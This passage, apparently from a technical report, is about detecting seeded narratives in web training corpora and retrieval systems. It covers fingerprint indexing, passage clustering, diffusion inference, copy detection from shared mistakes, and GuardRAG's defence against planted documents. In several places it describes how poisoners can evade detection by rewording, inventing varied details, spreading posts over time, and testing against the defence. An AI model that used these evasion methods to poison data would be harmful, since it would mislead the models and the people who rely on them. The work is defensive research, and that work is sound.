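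Kocur used a version of this test to check whether documents held back for testing also appeared in the training text. Although MinHash had already removed near-duplicates from the Polish corpus, 51 of 2,944 held-out documents had at least 90% of their five-word shingles somewhere in the training text. Many were newspaper issues whose copies had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, just below the threshold of 0.8.

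To find a seeded comment, the builder needs either a known copy to search for or an index that covers every passage. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) builds an index that stores only some of each page's shingles. The program hashes every four-word shingle and keeps the smallest hash in each window of six consecutive hashes. This guarantees that two texts that share nine consecutive words also share at least one stored hash, or fingerprint. The index records which pages contain each fingerprint, and where.

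Pages can share many scattered fingerprints without sharing a passage. The program therefore looks for a chain of at least five shared fingerprints that occur close together, with nearly the same spacing in both texts. In a test on 50.7 million web texts, this method had a precision of 100% at 90% recall, compared with 79% for counting shared fingerprints.

The shared passages in that test were around half a page long. A verbatim 40-word comment should produce about ten fingerprints, enough for a chain, but the ten-word Orvane seed would produce only about two. Searching for single sentences would mean accepting shorter chains and more false matches.

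Searching for one text took about 450 milliseconds. Searching for every text in the collection one at a time would take the same machine about 264 days, so the method suits a builder who already has a suspicious passage.

Olsen and colleagues deliberately treat paraphrases as non-matches because they want to find copied text that may infringe copyright. They also tested whole-document embeddings, which did far worse than guessing on Wikipedia articles, ranking paraphrased and reshuffled articles above pages that had a copied passage among unrelated text. Someone looking for reworded narratives would want those paraphrases, so the result is evidence that unrelated text dilutes a copied passage's effect on the embedding, not that embeddings are generally weak.

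### Indexing passages by meaning

To find reworded comments, a builder can embed passages instead of pages. Passage length matters a great deal, as the dilution table shows. Two 100-word passages that each include the 40-word comment have a similarity of only 0.31, so a length that suits news articles may be too long for comments. But a single sentence may be too short, since it often lacks the context needed to tell who "they" are or which company the writer means.

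If the page code shows paragraph and comment boundaries, it is better to split the page there. If not, the page can be split into overlapping 50-word passages, one starting every 25 words, so that most of a comment falls within at least one of them. An 800-word page then produces 31 passages.

At the earlier rates, embedding a billion such pages would cost about $22,000, twice the cost of embedding each page once. Storage is a bigger problem, because the 31 billion embeddings would take up about 95 terabytes with 768 numbers each, or 16 terabytes with 128.

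The later steps are the same as for whole pages. A builder groups the passages by similarity, writes out the main claim of each suspicious group, and checks every passage in the group against it. This check is necessary because a reply denying the claim is often in the same group.

### Aligning the matching parts

An index shows which pages may share a passage, but not exactly where that passage begins and ends. Plagiarism researchers face the same problem when a student copies part of an essay. *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (2025) describes most existing methods as seeding, extension and filtering. A program finds short matches, joins nearby ones into longer matches, and discards results that are too short or weak.

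The Smith–Waterman algorithm, developed for molecular sequences, finds the best-matching pair of regions in two texts. It adds points for matching characters and subtracts points for substitutions and gaps, so it tolerates small edits. Its running time grows with the product of the two lengths. Comparing two 5,000-character pages takes 25 million steps, which is fine for checking a suspicious pair but impractical for every pair in a large corpus.

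The 2025 paper also describes a way to run MinHash on every possible passage without choosing boundaries in advance. A 1,000-token page has about 450,000 stretches of 50 tokens or more. Neighbouring stretches usually have the same minimum hash, so an index can store them as one group. For each hash function, the number of groups is proportional to the page length divided by the minimum passage length (here, 1,000 / 50 = 20).

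All of these methods compare wording. A builder can instead align paraphrases by starting from pairs of sentences with similar embeddings and extending those matches. A one-sentence comment offers little to extend, so finding it depends mostly on the passage index.

### Separating comments from the main text

Web pages usually mark comments in their code, so a builder can treat them differently from the article. *AICC* (2025) describes an extractor that labels each block of a page as main content or not and copies out only the main blocks, so it can't invent text.

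Developers disagree about whether to keep comments when extracting a page's main content. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) instructs a model to leave them out. *ReScraper* (2026) treats reader comments on an article as optional, but counts comments on forums and question-and-answer sites as main content.

Removing all article comments would stop most of the campaign that Graf and colleagues simulated, but it would also remove much ordinary opinion. It would not affect forum posts, guest paragraphs or sponsored asides.

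A less destructive option is to store each comment as a separate document linked to its page. This removes the dilution, because the comment is the whole text and *w* is 1. MinHash can then catch lightly edited copies, and embeddings can catch paraphrases. The builder can reattach the remaining comments afterwards.

### Comparing crawls of the same page

Graf and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, comparing snapshots of pages over time and flagging pages that gain user-submitted text. A builder could align the old and new versions, extract the additions and search those for clusters. If a thousand unrelated pages each gained a sentence about Orvane in the same month, those sentences would be much easier to spot among the additions than in the full corpus.

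The comparison between versions of a page has to come before duplicate removal. Adding a 40-word comment to a 760-word page gives the two versions a Jaccard similarity of 0.95, so MinHash treats them as copies. *Olmo 3* kept only the most recent version in each such group, which would be the one with the planted comment.

Many pages appear in only one crawl, and a seeder's paragraph may be in a page from the start. Real news also prompts comments on many sites at once, so a burst of additions is a reason to check the text but doesn't prove there is a campaign.

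### The flood of innocent matches

Most repeated passages on the web are harmless. In the 2021 study, repeated runs of at least 50 tokens made up 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that an average of 21.67% of the text in long web documents, measured in bytes, was duplicated. At C4's rate, a trillion-token corpus would contain 72 billion tokens of repeated text, while 1,000 copies of a 50-token comment would account for 50,000 tokens.

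A detector can remove most matches on menus and bylines by counting websites instead of pages, since one site may repeat the same menu or byline on 100,000 pages. Cookie notices and prompts to leave a reply appear on many sites, but the detector can exclude them because they make no claim about the world. It can use lists of known texts to exclude licences, scripture and famous quotations.

News quotations are harder to exclude because they make claims and spread across many sites. But a minister's remark usually appears in articles about the minister or the policy, while an automated seeder may post the Orvane comment under a cake recipe. Low similarity between a passage and the rest of its page is therefore a useful but weak signal, because real people also go off topic and a careful seeder can have a language model tie each comment to the article above it.

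### Cutting the passage or dropping the page

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) compares cutting out repeated passages of 50 tokens or more, dropping the pages that contain them, and masking them so that the model still reads them but does not learn to predict them. In small training runs without MinHash, the average score on three language tests was 47.2 with cutting, 45.8 with masking, and 47.8 or 48.0 with two versions of dropping. Without any duplicate removal, it was 43.5.

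Dropping whole pages may have done slightly better because pages full of repeated text tend to be poor in other ways. But the host pages in a comment campaign can be good, and dropping an 800-word page to remove a 40-word comment discards 760 words of original text.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides better evidence for cutting out the passage. The researchers tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving related knowledge of biology. Removing individual tokens weakened the models' medical knowledge as much as removing whole documents did, and did less damage to their knowledge of biology. At the largest size tested, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to perform as well on medical text as a model trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder. It needed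 about 1/30 to match a model trained with medical documents removed. A planted claim is much narrower than a field of knowledge, so the size of the advantage may not carry over.

Dropping pages would also let a seeder get other people's work removed. Once a builder's filter flags the Orvane comment, anyone could post it under every article that debunks the story, and the filter would remove those articles.

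Removing only the matched words can leave half a sentence behind, so cuts have to follow natural boundaries. *Olmo 3* removes some of these fragments by deleting a whole stretch of text if it begins and ends with repeated sequences and they cover at least 80% of it. For planted text, removing the entire comment or paragraph is cleaner. If the passage makes up most of the page, the builder can treat the whole page as a copy.

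## Tracking narratives over time and across sites

The methods described so far compare what pages contain and ignore when and where they appeared. A copy has to appear after its original, and sites under one owner tend to carry the same stories, so dates and web addresses can help explain how a narrative spread. Disinformation researchers have built systems that use both, mostly for news.

In *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025) describe a system that covers every step from crawling sites to mapping which sites copy which. They crawled 4,076 English-language news sites daily from January 2022 to July 2023 and collected 29 million articles. They classed about half the sites as reliable, a quarter as mixed and a quarter as unreliable, based mainly on ratings by the monitoring website Media Bias/Fact Check.

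### From articles to stories

The system splits each article into passages of at most 100 words, 428 million in total, and embeds each one with a model fine-tuned on news text. It then clusters the embeddings, which took the equivalent of 12 days on one A100 GPU. It drops any cluster in which one site supplied at least half the passages, since these are mostly page headers and author biographies. A language model summarizes each of the 146,212 remaining clusters, or stories.

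A "story" here is a set of documents about the same event or issue, which is broader than a narrative. Articles accusing Orvane and articles defending it would belong to the same story. The clustering threshold was also tuned for stories rather than narratives. Hanley and colleagues chose a cosine similarity of 0.50 because it gave the best F1 score, 0.793, on a benchmark of article pairs that people had graded on whether they covered the same story. Hanley and Durumeric (2025) report in *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings* that the graders were told to ignore style, framing and tone.

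The threshold is also loose. One example pair with a similarity of 0.50 describes two different Tesla crashes, one involving a fire engine and the other a motorcyclist.

### Clustering without choosing the number of clusters

K-means needs the number of clusters in advance, and nobody knows how many stories 4,076 sites will publish. DP-Means, which Kulis and Jordan (2011), in *Revisiting k-means*, introduced, needs a distance limit *λ* instead:

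1. Start with one cluster, centred on the average of all the points.
2. Measure each point's squared distance to every centre. If even the nearest centre is farther away than *λ*, make the point the centre of a new cluster. Otherwise, assign it to the nearest one.
3. Move each centre to the average of its members.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

With *k* clusters, and *μ* as the centre of the cluster that contains point *x*, each round lowers the following total or leaves it unchanged:

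Σ ‖*x* − *μ*‖² + *λk*

Every cluster adds *λ* to the total, so a new one lowers the total only if it reduces the distances by more than *λ*. The builder still controls the number of clusters, but through *λ*. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two texts is 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.50 corresponds to a *λ* of 1.

In the original DP-Means, the result depends on the order of the points, and a computer can't easily process them in parallel because any point may create a cluster that affects the next. *Revisiting DP-Means* (Dinari and Freifeld, 2022) solved the second problem by assigning all the points first, then turning only the most distant one into a new centre. Hanley and colleagues adapted this version to run on a GPU.

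DP-Means avoids the chaining described earlier because a passage has to be close to the cluster's centre, not just to another member. But two passages near the edge of a cluster may have little in common. If each has a similarity of 0.50 to the centre and they differ from it in unrelated ways, their similarity to each other is only 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5).

Some of the largest clusters are clearly too broad to be single stories. On reliable sites, one cluster of 57,453 articles contains company results, with the keywords "quarter, net, revenue, expense, loss", and another of 52,362 contains football reports, with the keywords "half, halftime, minute, goal, possession". A false story about one company's finances could go unnoticed in the company results cluster.

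### What the 99.3% precision figure covers

To check the clusters, Hanley and colleagues read up to 500 passages from each of 30 clusters, about 14,300 in all. They judged that 99.3% of the passages belonged in their assigned cluster. In the worst cluster, 95.6% did.

A passage counted as correct if it matched the cluster's summary, keywords and other passages. Broad clusters pass this test easily, since their summaries will be broad too. A cluster with the keywords "eyesight, blindness, blind, eye, sight" scored 99.4%, although those keywords describe a subject rather than a story.

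Thirty clusters are also a small sample of 146,212. If one cluster in ten were badly mixed, or some 14,000 in total, a random sample of 30 would still contain none of them about 4% of the time, so the figure can't rule this out.

This check did not measure recall, so the share of a story's passages that ended up in its cluster is unknown. The only test that counted misses was the benchmark that produced the 0.793 figure, and it used pairs of whole articles, not passages.

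### Adding stance

Embeddings often place a denial beside the accusation, so one story can contain both. The system therefore runs a separate stance classifier after clustering. The classifier takes a passage and a noun, such as "Ukraine" or "vaccine", and labels the passage as for, against or neutral.

To choose the nouns, Hanley and colleagues found words unusually common in each cluster and kept the 5,000 most frequent across the dataset. Classifying 96.3 million pairs of passages and nouns took another 15 GPU-days. The classifier's F1 score was 0.78 on a test with unfamiliar subjects and 0.85 on a news dataset.

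A second classifier used each site's stances to predict whether the site was unreliable. It was right for 85.9% of sites, but always answering "not unreliable" would have been right for about 75%.

Passages on the same side can still make different claims, as with the linear maps described earlier. In a narrow cluster about the insurance story, the label would usually separate accusations from denials, but in a broad cluster about chatbots, it would mix the accusation with every other complaint.

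### Inferring who copies whom from dates

Sites often don't reveal where they found a story. *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause, 2010) proposes working this out from publication times alone. Its algorithm, NETINF, starts with a record of which sites published each story and when. If one site publishes many stories soon after another site does, the algorithm infers a link between the two sites.

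NETINF assumes that each site got the story from exactly one earlier site, and that an earlier site is less likely to be the source the longer the delay between the two. In one version of the model, the probability that a story passed from one site to another after a delay Δ is proportional to *e*^(−Δ/*α*), where *α* sets how quickly the probability falls.

Suppose *α* is one day, and sites A, B and C publish the Orvane story on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. B is more likely than A to be C's source, with a weight of 0.37 (*e*^−1) compared with 0.14 (*e*^−2). But if C has also followed A on 40 other stories that B never published, a link from A to C explains far more of the data.

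The algorithm begins with no links. It calculates how much each possible link would raise the probability of the observed times, adds the link that raises it most, and repeats. To save time, it considers only the most likely route for each story. Each added link tends to help less than the last, and Gomez-Rogriguez and colleagues use this property to prove that the greedy method gets close to the best possible network. In their tests on real and synthetic data, it found more than 90% of the links.

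Hanley and colleagues stopped adding links once they had 90% of the total gain, which took 37,670 steps. They estimated that reliable sites got 60% of their copied articles from other reliable sites and 10% from unreliable ones. For stories that unreliable sites had covered most, the share from unreliable sites rose to 44%. Part of that increase comes from the selection, because those stories give the algorithm more unreliable sites to pick as sources.

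Not all of these links are likely to represent copying. The average delay was 38.4 days, and a site that covers a subject five weeks after another may have returned to it independently. Two sites that reprint the same press release can look like a source and its copier. NETINF also assumes that the network stays fixed, although sites change owners and suppliers.

Copying a narrative does not imply agreement with it. Among reliable sites, Science-Based Medicine appeared to be the most influenced by anti-vaccine stories, but it quotes such claims often because it reports on them. A corpus builder who removed sites because they appeared influenced would remove one of the sites that rebut the narrative.

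### A network of ostensibly local sites

Hanley and colleagues ran NETINF on 40,325 stories published mainly by unreliable and mixed sites, then searched the resulting network for groups of closely linked sites. One group had 338 sites that seemed to offer local news, with names such as southindynews.com and northalaskanews.com. Registration records showed that they all used the same domain registrar, and the researchers found that one company, Metric Media, which publishes software-generated articles, owned and ran them all.

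The algorithm had no information about ownership, so this is a success. But the same analysis also produced groups of 885 mainstream and tabloid sites, 492 locally oriented news sites and 334 international sites. Only outside evidence about names, registration and ownership distinguished the 338 sites from these other groups.

These sites also largely repeated the same text, so MinHash could probably have connected many of them without using dates. The case is therefore weak evidence that timing would expose a network whose owner rewords every story.

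### Earlier systems and their successors

The 2025 system grew out of two earlier ones. *Happenstance* (Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric, 2022) used HDBSCAN to cluster sentences from 2,683 articles on ten pro-Russian sites, which left a third of the sentences outside any cluster. It then matched the clusters to Reddit comments and found related topics in 39.6% of comments on a forum about Russia, compared with 8.86% on a general politics forum. *Specious Sites* (Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric, 2023) switched to passages and DP-Means so that it could update its clusters every day. It found 52,036 narratives on 1,334 unreliable sites, using a stricter threshold of 0.60. It credited each narrative to whichever of those sites published it on the first day, so a story that began in a mainstream newspaper would still get an unreliable "originator". The 2025 version added the mainstream sites, stance and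 NETINF.

Hanley and Durumeric have since extended the clustering to 54 languages. They trained a model in which the first quarter of each embedding separates broad themes, the first half separates topics and the full embedding separates individual events. At the event level, their clustering had an F1 score of 0.795, compared with 0.608 for BERTopic, a popular tool based on HDBSCAN. To measure alignment between languages, they compared how the model arranged the same articles in English and in translation. The average alignment score was 0.753, but Burmese scored only 0.452. For most of the 54 languages, they trained and tested the model only on machine translations, so results on original text may be worse.

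Other successors use language models to write the narratives themselves. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *From Repetition to Recognition*, had a model extract claims from each document, grouped the claims, and had the model write one sentence for each group. One of their datasets, PolyNarrative, has 1,892 news articles, mainly about the war in Ukraine and climate change. With HDBSCAN, the smallest permitted cluster size largely determined whether the second subject appeared at all:

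| Smallest cluster allowed | Narratives produced | About Ukraine | About climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 claims (default) | 141 | 83.0% | 2.1% |
| 15 | 332 | 52.1% | 33.7% |
| 5 | 1,300 | 52.1% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 4,069 | 55.8% | 27.3% |

At its default setting, the algorithm classified the smaller groups of climate claims as noise. The automatic scores did not reflect this, so a builder who used the algorithm on a web corpus could lose a whole subject without noticing.

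An alternative method that linked claims in a graph kept both subjects at every setting. In its main configuration, 30% to 38% of narratives came from a single claim, and annotators recognised many of these as disinformation they already knew. In a small sample of a corpus, a single claim may be all that is left of a reworded campaign, even though it may seem harmless to a corpus builder, who worries about repetition.

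In the study by Upravitelev and colleagues, the annotators were two of the paper's authors, and they often disagreed about which narratives were new. The team also tried two language models, but these were no substitute for the annotators, because the models' answers matched each other more closely than they matched either person's.

Shared tasks, in which many teams work on the same data, have concentrated on labelling. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) describes a competition on news in Bulgarian, English, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian. One subtask is to decide whether an article presents a person or organisation as a protagonist, an antagonist or an innocent party. The competition's articles make up the PolyNarrative dataset, whose narrative labels come from a fixed list. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately on these labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement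 and 0 for chance, was 0.57 for broad narratives and 0.48 for specific ones. In *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (2024), teams wrote annotation guidelines and labelled social media posts in five languages. Neither task measures how many of a narrative's copies a system finds among millions of other pages, which is what a corpus builder most needs to know.

### What carries over to a training corpus

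Splitting pages into passages and clustering them around centres should work on any kind of text, but it is expensive at scale. A billion pages of 800 words make 8 billion passages, about 19 times as many as Hanley and colleagues had. DP-Means compares every passage with every centre, so if the number of clusters grows at the same rate, the computation grows about 350-fold, to roughly 4,200 GPU-days. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, that would cost about $200,000.

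The rule about clusters from one site needs changing. Forums and blogging platforms host many authors at one address, so the rule could discard a genuine public discussion. It would also hide a seeder who put all 1,000 Orvane pages on one site, and those pages would add just as much to the dose as pages spread across many sites. A builder should set such clusters aside for a separate check instead of discarding them.

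Timing is much harder to use. Hanley and colleagues visited every site daily, so they could independently check the dates that pages gave. Common Crawl's monthly crawls may first pick up a page years after publication, and the page's own date may be missing or false. Hanley and colleagues also measured how delays differed between types of site, and the differences were mostly between half a day and eight days, too short to show up in a monthly record.

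Poor dates also rule out the common method of reducing comparisons by comparing only articles that fall within the same moving time window. Nicholls and Bright (2018) used this method in *Understanding news story chains using information retrieval and network clustering techniques*. Someone seeding a narrative could also evade the window by spacing out the copies.

Even perfect dates would reveal little about a planned campaign. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, calls it a strong signal of coordination when a group of accounts shares the same complex narrative simultaneously. That may be true of social media accounts, but news sites also publish the same story simultaneously whenever an agency sends out a report. Whoever seeds a narrative can also schedule the pages at random over a year. NETINF would then infer links from the order of the dates, which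 would be meaningless because the same program produced every page and none copied another.

The number of sites is another obstacle. Among 4,076 sites there are 16.6 million possible links, and among ten million there are 100 trillion. Most small sites share too few stories with any other site to show a pattern, and many stop publishing. Of the 2,514 candidate sites for the 2023 system, only 1,334 were still running and publishing. Nobody has rated millions of sites for reliability either.

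Much of the web isn't news. A product review or a forum thread about work often isn't prompted by an event, and a common opinion has no starting date. If NETINF processed the pages that predict AI will put many people out of work, it would treat each later page as derived from an earlier one, even though most of the writers had probably reached that view on their own.

A builder can still use the overlap between sites, which doesn't require dates. Once text comparison has found a suspicious cluster, the builder can look up which other clusters contain the same sites. Suppose two sites each published 100 of the 146,212 stories. If they had chosen at random, they would share 0.07 stories on average, so 20 shared stories would need an explanation. The count should leave out elections, wars and other stories that nearly everyone covers. Sites that still share obscure stories may have the same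 owner, news agency or interests, and registration records like those for the Metric Media sites are an easy way to start finding out which.

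## Judging whether a cluster is manufactured or widely believed

Suppose every earlier step has worked and produced a clean cluster of 1,000 pages that accuse Orvane of passing messages to insurers. The count would be the same whether one firm wrote all the pages or 1,000 angry customers wrote one each. A large cluster is evidence that a claim is being repeated, which can happen for several reasons.

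### Why many pages make the same claim

| Cause | Who wrote the text | Do the publishers hold the view? |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | A few coordinated authors posing as many | The pages don't reveal it |
| Syndication | One reporter or news agency | Not necessarily |
| Press release | One organisation | Not necessarily |
| Advocacy template | One group, openly | Usually |
| Independent agreement | Each author separately | Yes |
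| Believers repeating a seeded claim | Each believer, after the seeder | Yes |

Ordinary publishing habits account for much of the repetition in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Of the 150 matching pairs the researchers labelled, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 were shared between outlets with the same owner, 22 were other syndicated material, 8 reproduced a press release, and one was an article that an aggregator had republished. The other 27 were false matches on text such as login pages. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two of the researchers mostly agreed with them when they labelled a sample blind. No label covered campaigns, so the study can't show how common those are.

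Advocacy groups also openly produce identical text. In *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), a coordination detector flagged accounts that all posted the same sentence about civilians in war. The posts were part of a ceasefire appeal that a Quaker lobbying group, the Friends Committee on National Legislation, had launched on its website. The accounts posted almost nothing else of their own but retweeted heavily, so some may have been bots.

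A single cluster can also have several causes. The air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received a flood of emails before it voted on clean-heat rules. Canary Media reports that a public-affairs consultant ran the email campaign, while the local gas utility and its allies separately urged mayors and other officials to send letters. According to Government Technology, the regulator contacted a small number of the apparent senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed sending a message, and three knew nothing about it. The regulator said five replies were too few to draw a conclusion. Even if they were a random sample, the share of emails sent without the person's knowledge could be anywhere from about 23% to 88%.

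The last cause in the table is the most awkward, because a successful campaign persuades people. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) simulated a set of Telegram channels with a language model and planted a fictional story in some of them. In each of two runs, 15 ordinary channels restated the story in their own posts, and a similarity detector flagged 11 of them as members of the campaign, compared with about half of the other ordinary channels. Real people persuaded in this way would sincerely hold the view, even though a campaign started it.

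### Independence is the thing to estimate

Two pages are independent if neither author took the claim from the other and they didn't both take it from a common source. Metales and colleagues point out that independence is separate from how similar the wording is, which a program can measure, and from whether the claim is true. Ten independent reporters can make the same error, and copied information can be correct. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) describes 11 stock-price sites that all took their data from one company, and the data were 92% accurate.

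Independence is also a matter of degree. Hardly anyone forms a political opinion without reading other people's, and *Attentional DoS* (2026) notes that some research on social media now estimates how coordinated accounts are instead of classifying them as coordinated or not. For a cluster, it is useful to estimate how many separate decisions were made to make the claim, which could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000 for the Orvane pages.

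### Detecting copying from shared mistakes

Database researchers studied a simpler version of this problem: how to combine websites that gave conflicting answers to factual questions. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) wanted to choose the right answer by majority vote without counting copied answers as extra votes. Their method treats shared mistakes as evidence of copying, much as a teacher would if two pupils gave the same wrong answers. Accurate sources often agree without copying because each question has one right answer, but independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistakes because there are many possible wrong answers.

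Let *ε* be the chance that a source gets an answer wrong, *n* the number of possible wrong answers, and *c* the chance that a copier copies any given answer. Two independent sources are both right with probability (1 − *ε*)² and make the same mistake with probability *ε*²/*n*. If one copies from the other, the chance of a shared mistake rises to *εc* + (1 − *c*)*ε*²/*n*, because a copied answer is wrong whenever the original is. With an accuracy of 0.8, ten possible errors and a copying probability of 0.8, the numbers are:

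| What two sources do on one question | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same true answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Give the same false answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| Give different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

The ratios multiply across questions. Suppose the chance of copying between two sites was 20% before anyone compared them, and they turn out to agree on ten questions and differ on two. The chance falls to about 6% if all ten shared answers are true, but rises to about 99% if two of the ten are false.

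The method starts without a list of correct answers. It estimates which sources copy, reduces the weight of copied votes, picks the answers with the most support, and repeats until the answers settle. It weights each vote by the chance that the source gave that answer independently of the sources already counted. If 1,000 sites certainly copied from one another with *c* at 0.8, their votes would add up to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, or 1.25 votes.

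Dong and colleagues tested this on 877 online bookstores that often disagreed about who wrote a book. A simple majority vote gave the right authors for 71 of 100 books. Allowing for copying raised that to 83, and also allowing for each store's accuracy and similar spellings raised it to 89.

### Using invented details instead of wrong answers

If nobody knows whether Orvane shares messages, a builder can't count shared mistakes, but can count shared arbitrary details instead. Suppose many of the articles say that a customer's premium rose by 37%. If two authors who each made up a figure would match with probability *q*, the ratio for a shared figure is *c*/*q* + 1 − *c*. At *q* = 1/50 the ratio is again about 40. If half of all authors would write that the premium doubled, a match on that detail has a ratio of only 1.8. Dong and colleagues make the same adjustment, treating a false answer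 that many sources give as weak evidence of copying.

A shared detail points to a common source, which may be innocent. Hundreds of independent writers could have taken the 37% from one court filing, so the builder has to look for a public origin before treating the figure as a sign of a campaign. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes a related problem, which is that shared mistakes can't expose sources that copy from a reliable one.

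A program can do part of this comparison. Metales and colleagues extract the names, dates, figures and quotations from two reports of the same event and calculate what share of the later report's items are new. If fewer than 40% are new, the program treats the later report as a copy. It caught 81–91% of rewrites by three language models and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. MinHash had matched none of the rewrites.

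The test did much worse on rewriting by people than by language models. It caught only 11 of 63 pairs of real articles that came from the same source, because journalists who rework an agency story add their own names and figures, while the language models were told to keep every name and number. When one model was also told to add invented details, the share of rewrites caught fell from 91% to 74%. The test almost never linked articles from two outlets that agree on a lie and then write it up separately, because they have no text to copy.

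Judging a group is somewhat easier than judging a pair. The program linked every copy to the original or to another copy in 17 of 20 sets of ten plain rewrites. When the rewrites included invented details, it did so in 10 of 20 sets.

The older method does even worse when sources vary their answers deliberately. Dong and colleagues simulated a group of sources that tried to get one false answer accepted against 25 others. Even 1,000 members failed when they copied one another on everything else, but six were enough when they varied about half of their other answers. A shared invented detail is therefore strong evidence of a common source, but finding no shared details is only weak evidence that sources are independent.

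### Why the method fails for opinions

Questions of opinion have no correct answer, and most disputed questions have only two or three common answers. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009) add in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* that one person's opinions tend to be correlated. Two sources that agree on a narrow set of political questions may simply share political beliefs, just as science-fiction fans may give similar ratings to every *Star Wars* film.

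The copying formula counts each question as independent evidence. Suppose opinion is evenly split on ten questions and two writers agree on all ten. Each agreement has a ratio of 1.8, so together they make copying look about 357 times more likely. But if party loyalty decides all ten answers, the ten agreements count as only one, and the correct ratio is 1.8. Without that correction, the method would identify any political movement as a group of copiers.

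The same difficulty arises with the claim that AI will put many people out of work. Its supporters share a conclusion and often a few familiar arguments, all of which they could have reached separately. A builder can still compare incidental details in their pages, such as anecdotes and unusual numbers, but a page that only states the opinion may contain none.

### Planted documents sit close together

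Another approach is to measure how tightly a cluster's embeddings are packed. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this to protect assistants that retrieve documents before answering. When an attacker plants several documents that support the same wrong answer, GuardRAG is meant to remove them before the assistant's model reads them.

The method retrieves ten documents, drops near-duplicates and clusters the rest. It then gives each cluster of three or more documents a suspicion score, which is the product of its similarity to the question, the logarithm of its size plus one, and its compactness (roughly, one divided by the average distance to the cluster's centre). It deletes the cluster with the highest score, whether or not anyone planted it.

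In 896 of 900 test cases, the planted documents were closer to one another on average than to the honest ones, and in 862 cases they all fell into a single cluster. In one typical setting, the program cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 6%.

These figures are weaker evidence about authorship than they seem. The planted documents all made one claim that the honest ones didn't, so any embedding that captures meaning should separate them. It is harder to distinguish planted pages from pages by unconnected people who say the same thing. Jiao and colleagues came closest to testing this when they added reworded versions of correct passages and planted nothing. The program then removed 36% of the honest documents, and the model's accuracy fell from 90% on the original documents to 72%.

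Honest and planted documents can also be grouped together because they cover the same subject. For a question about which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania, five planted passages named the wrong county and four honest ones named the right one, but all nine ended up in one cluster. The program deleted that cluster, which left the model with a page of apartment listings. The model still answered correctly, presumably from memory.

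### Would tightness survive variety and scale?

The program still removed 99% of the planted documents when attackers split them into two groups with different content. When attackers could test their documents against the defence, it removed only 72%, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time. Even these attackers had to keep every document close enough to one question for the assistant to retrieve it. Someone seeding a training corpus can tell the Orvane story in any genre and at any length, so a tight cluster would probably be a weaker sign of planting there.

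At the scale of a whole corpus, there is no question to compare clusters with, so the score can use only their size and compactness. Suppose the 1,000 Orvane pages are on average 0.4 from their centre, while a million pages about AI and jobs are on average 0.7 from theirs. The Orvane cluster scores about 17 and the jobs cluster about 20, so the widely held opinion would look more suspicious simply because more people hold it.

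Tightness may also become less informative as ordinary writers use language models. In the Telegram simulation, one model generated the text for every channel. The typical ordinary channel scored about 40 times higher for similarity to other channels than in real data, and no detector could find the campaign.

### Variety, timing, disagreement and surveys

Independent supporters of a view tend to give different reasons and draw on their own experience, so a cluster that rewords one argument is more suspicious than one that makes twenty different arguments. But variety is easy to fake. Graf and colleagues faked it in their brand texts, and a seeder can ask a language model to invent customers of every age and occupation.

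Timing sometimes helps. Berti-Equille and colleagues suggest looking for sources that make the same updates at about the same time, especially if few others do. If a set of blogs all changed the premium increase from 37% to 41% in the same week, that would be hard to explain by chance. Simultaneous publication alone is much weaker evidence, because a major event can also make many channels post at once. On the first day of the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, the 195 real channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis had collected posted 10,201 messages about the region's conflicts, about ten times the usual number. The researchers also planted artificial campaigns in this data. A synchrony detector found channels that posted within five minutes of one another, but it did no better than chance when the posts were spread over six hours. NETINF has the same weakness.

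Disagreement is a less obvious signal that a claim is widely believed. People argue about opinions that many of them hold, so the jobs claim should attract rebuttals, qualifications and jokes. It would be odd for a thousand accusations against an obscure chatbot to draw no reply. However, many true and uncontroversial claims also go unanswered, and a seeder could publish a few weak denials for realism. None of the studies above tested this signal. A builder who wants to use it has to count denials separately from the cluster.

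Surveys are the best evidence that a view exists outside the corpus, because a seeder can't add respondents to a properly sampled poll. If 40% of adults say that AI will cost many people their jobs, finding that claim on a million pages needs no special explanation. But pollsters ask about few claims, usually in large countries, and nobody would commission a poll about Orvane. A poll also can't show whether a particular page is genuine, since a seeder can write thousands of fake testimonials for a view that millions sincerely hold. And a view may be common because an earlier campaign spread it.

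### Why an accurate test is usually wrong

Suppose a corpus has a million large clusters and a campaign produced 1,000 of them. A builder combines the signals into a test that catches 95% of manufactured clusters and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. That would be an impressive test, and nearly all its alarms would be false:

| | Manufactured | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters in the corpus | 1,000 | 999,000 |
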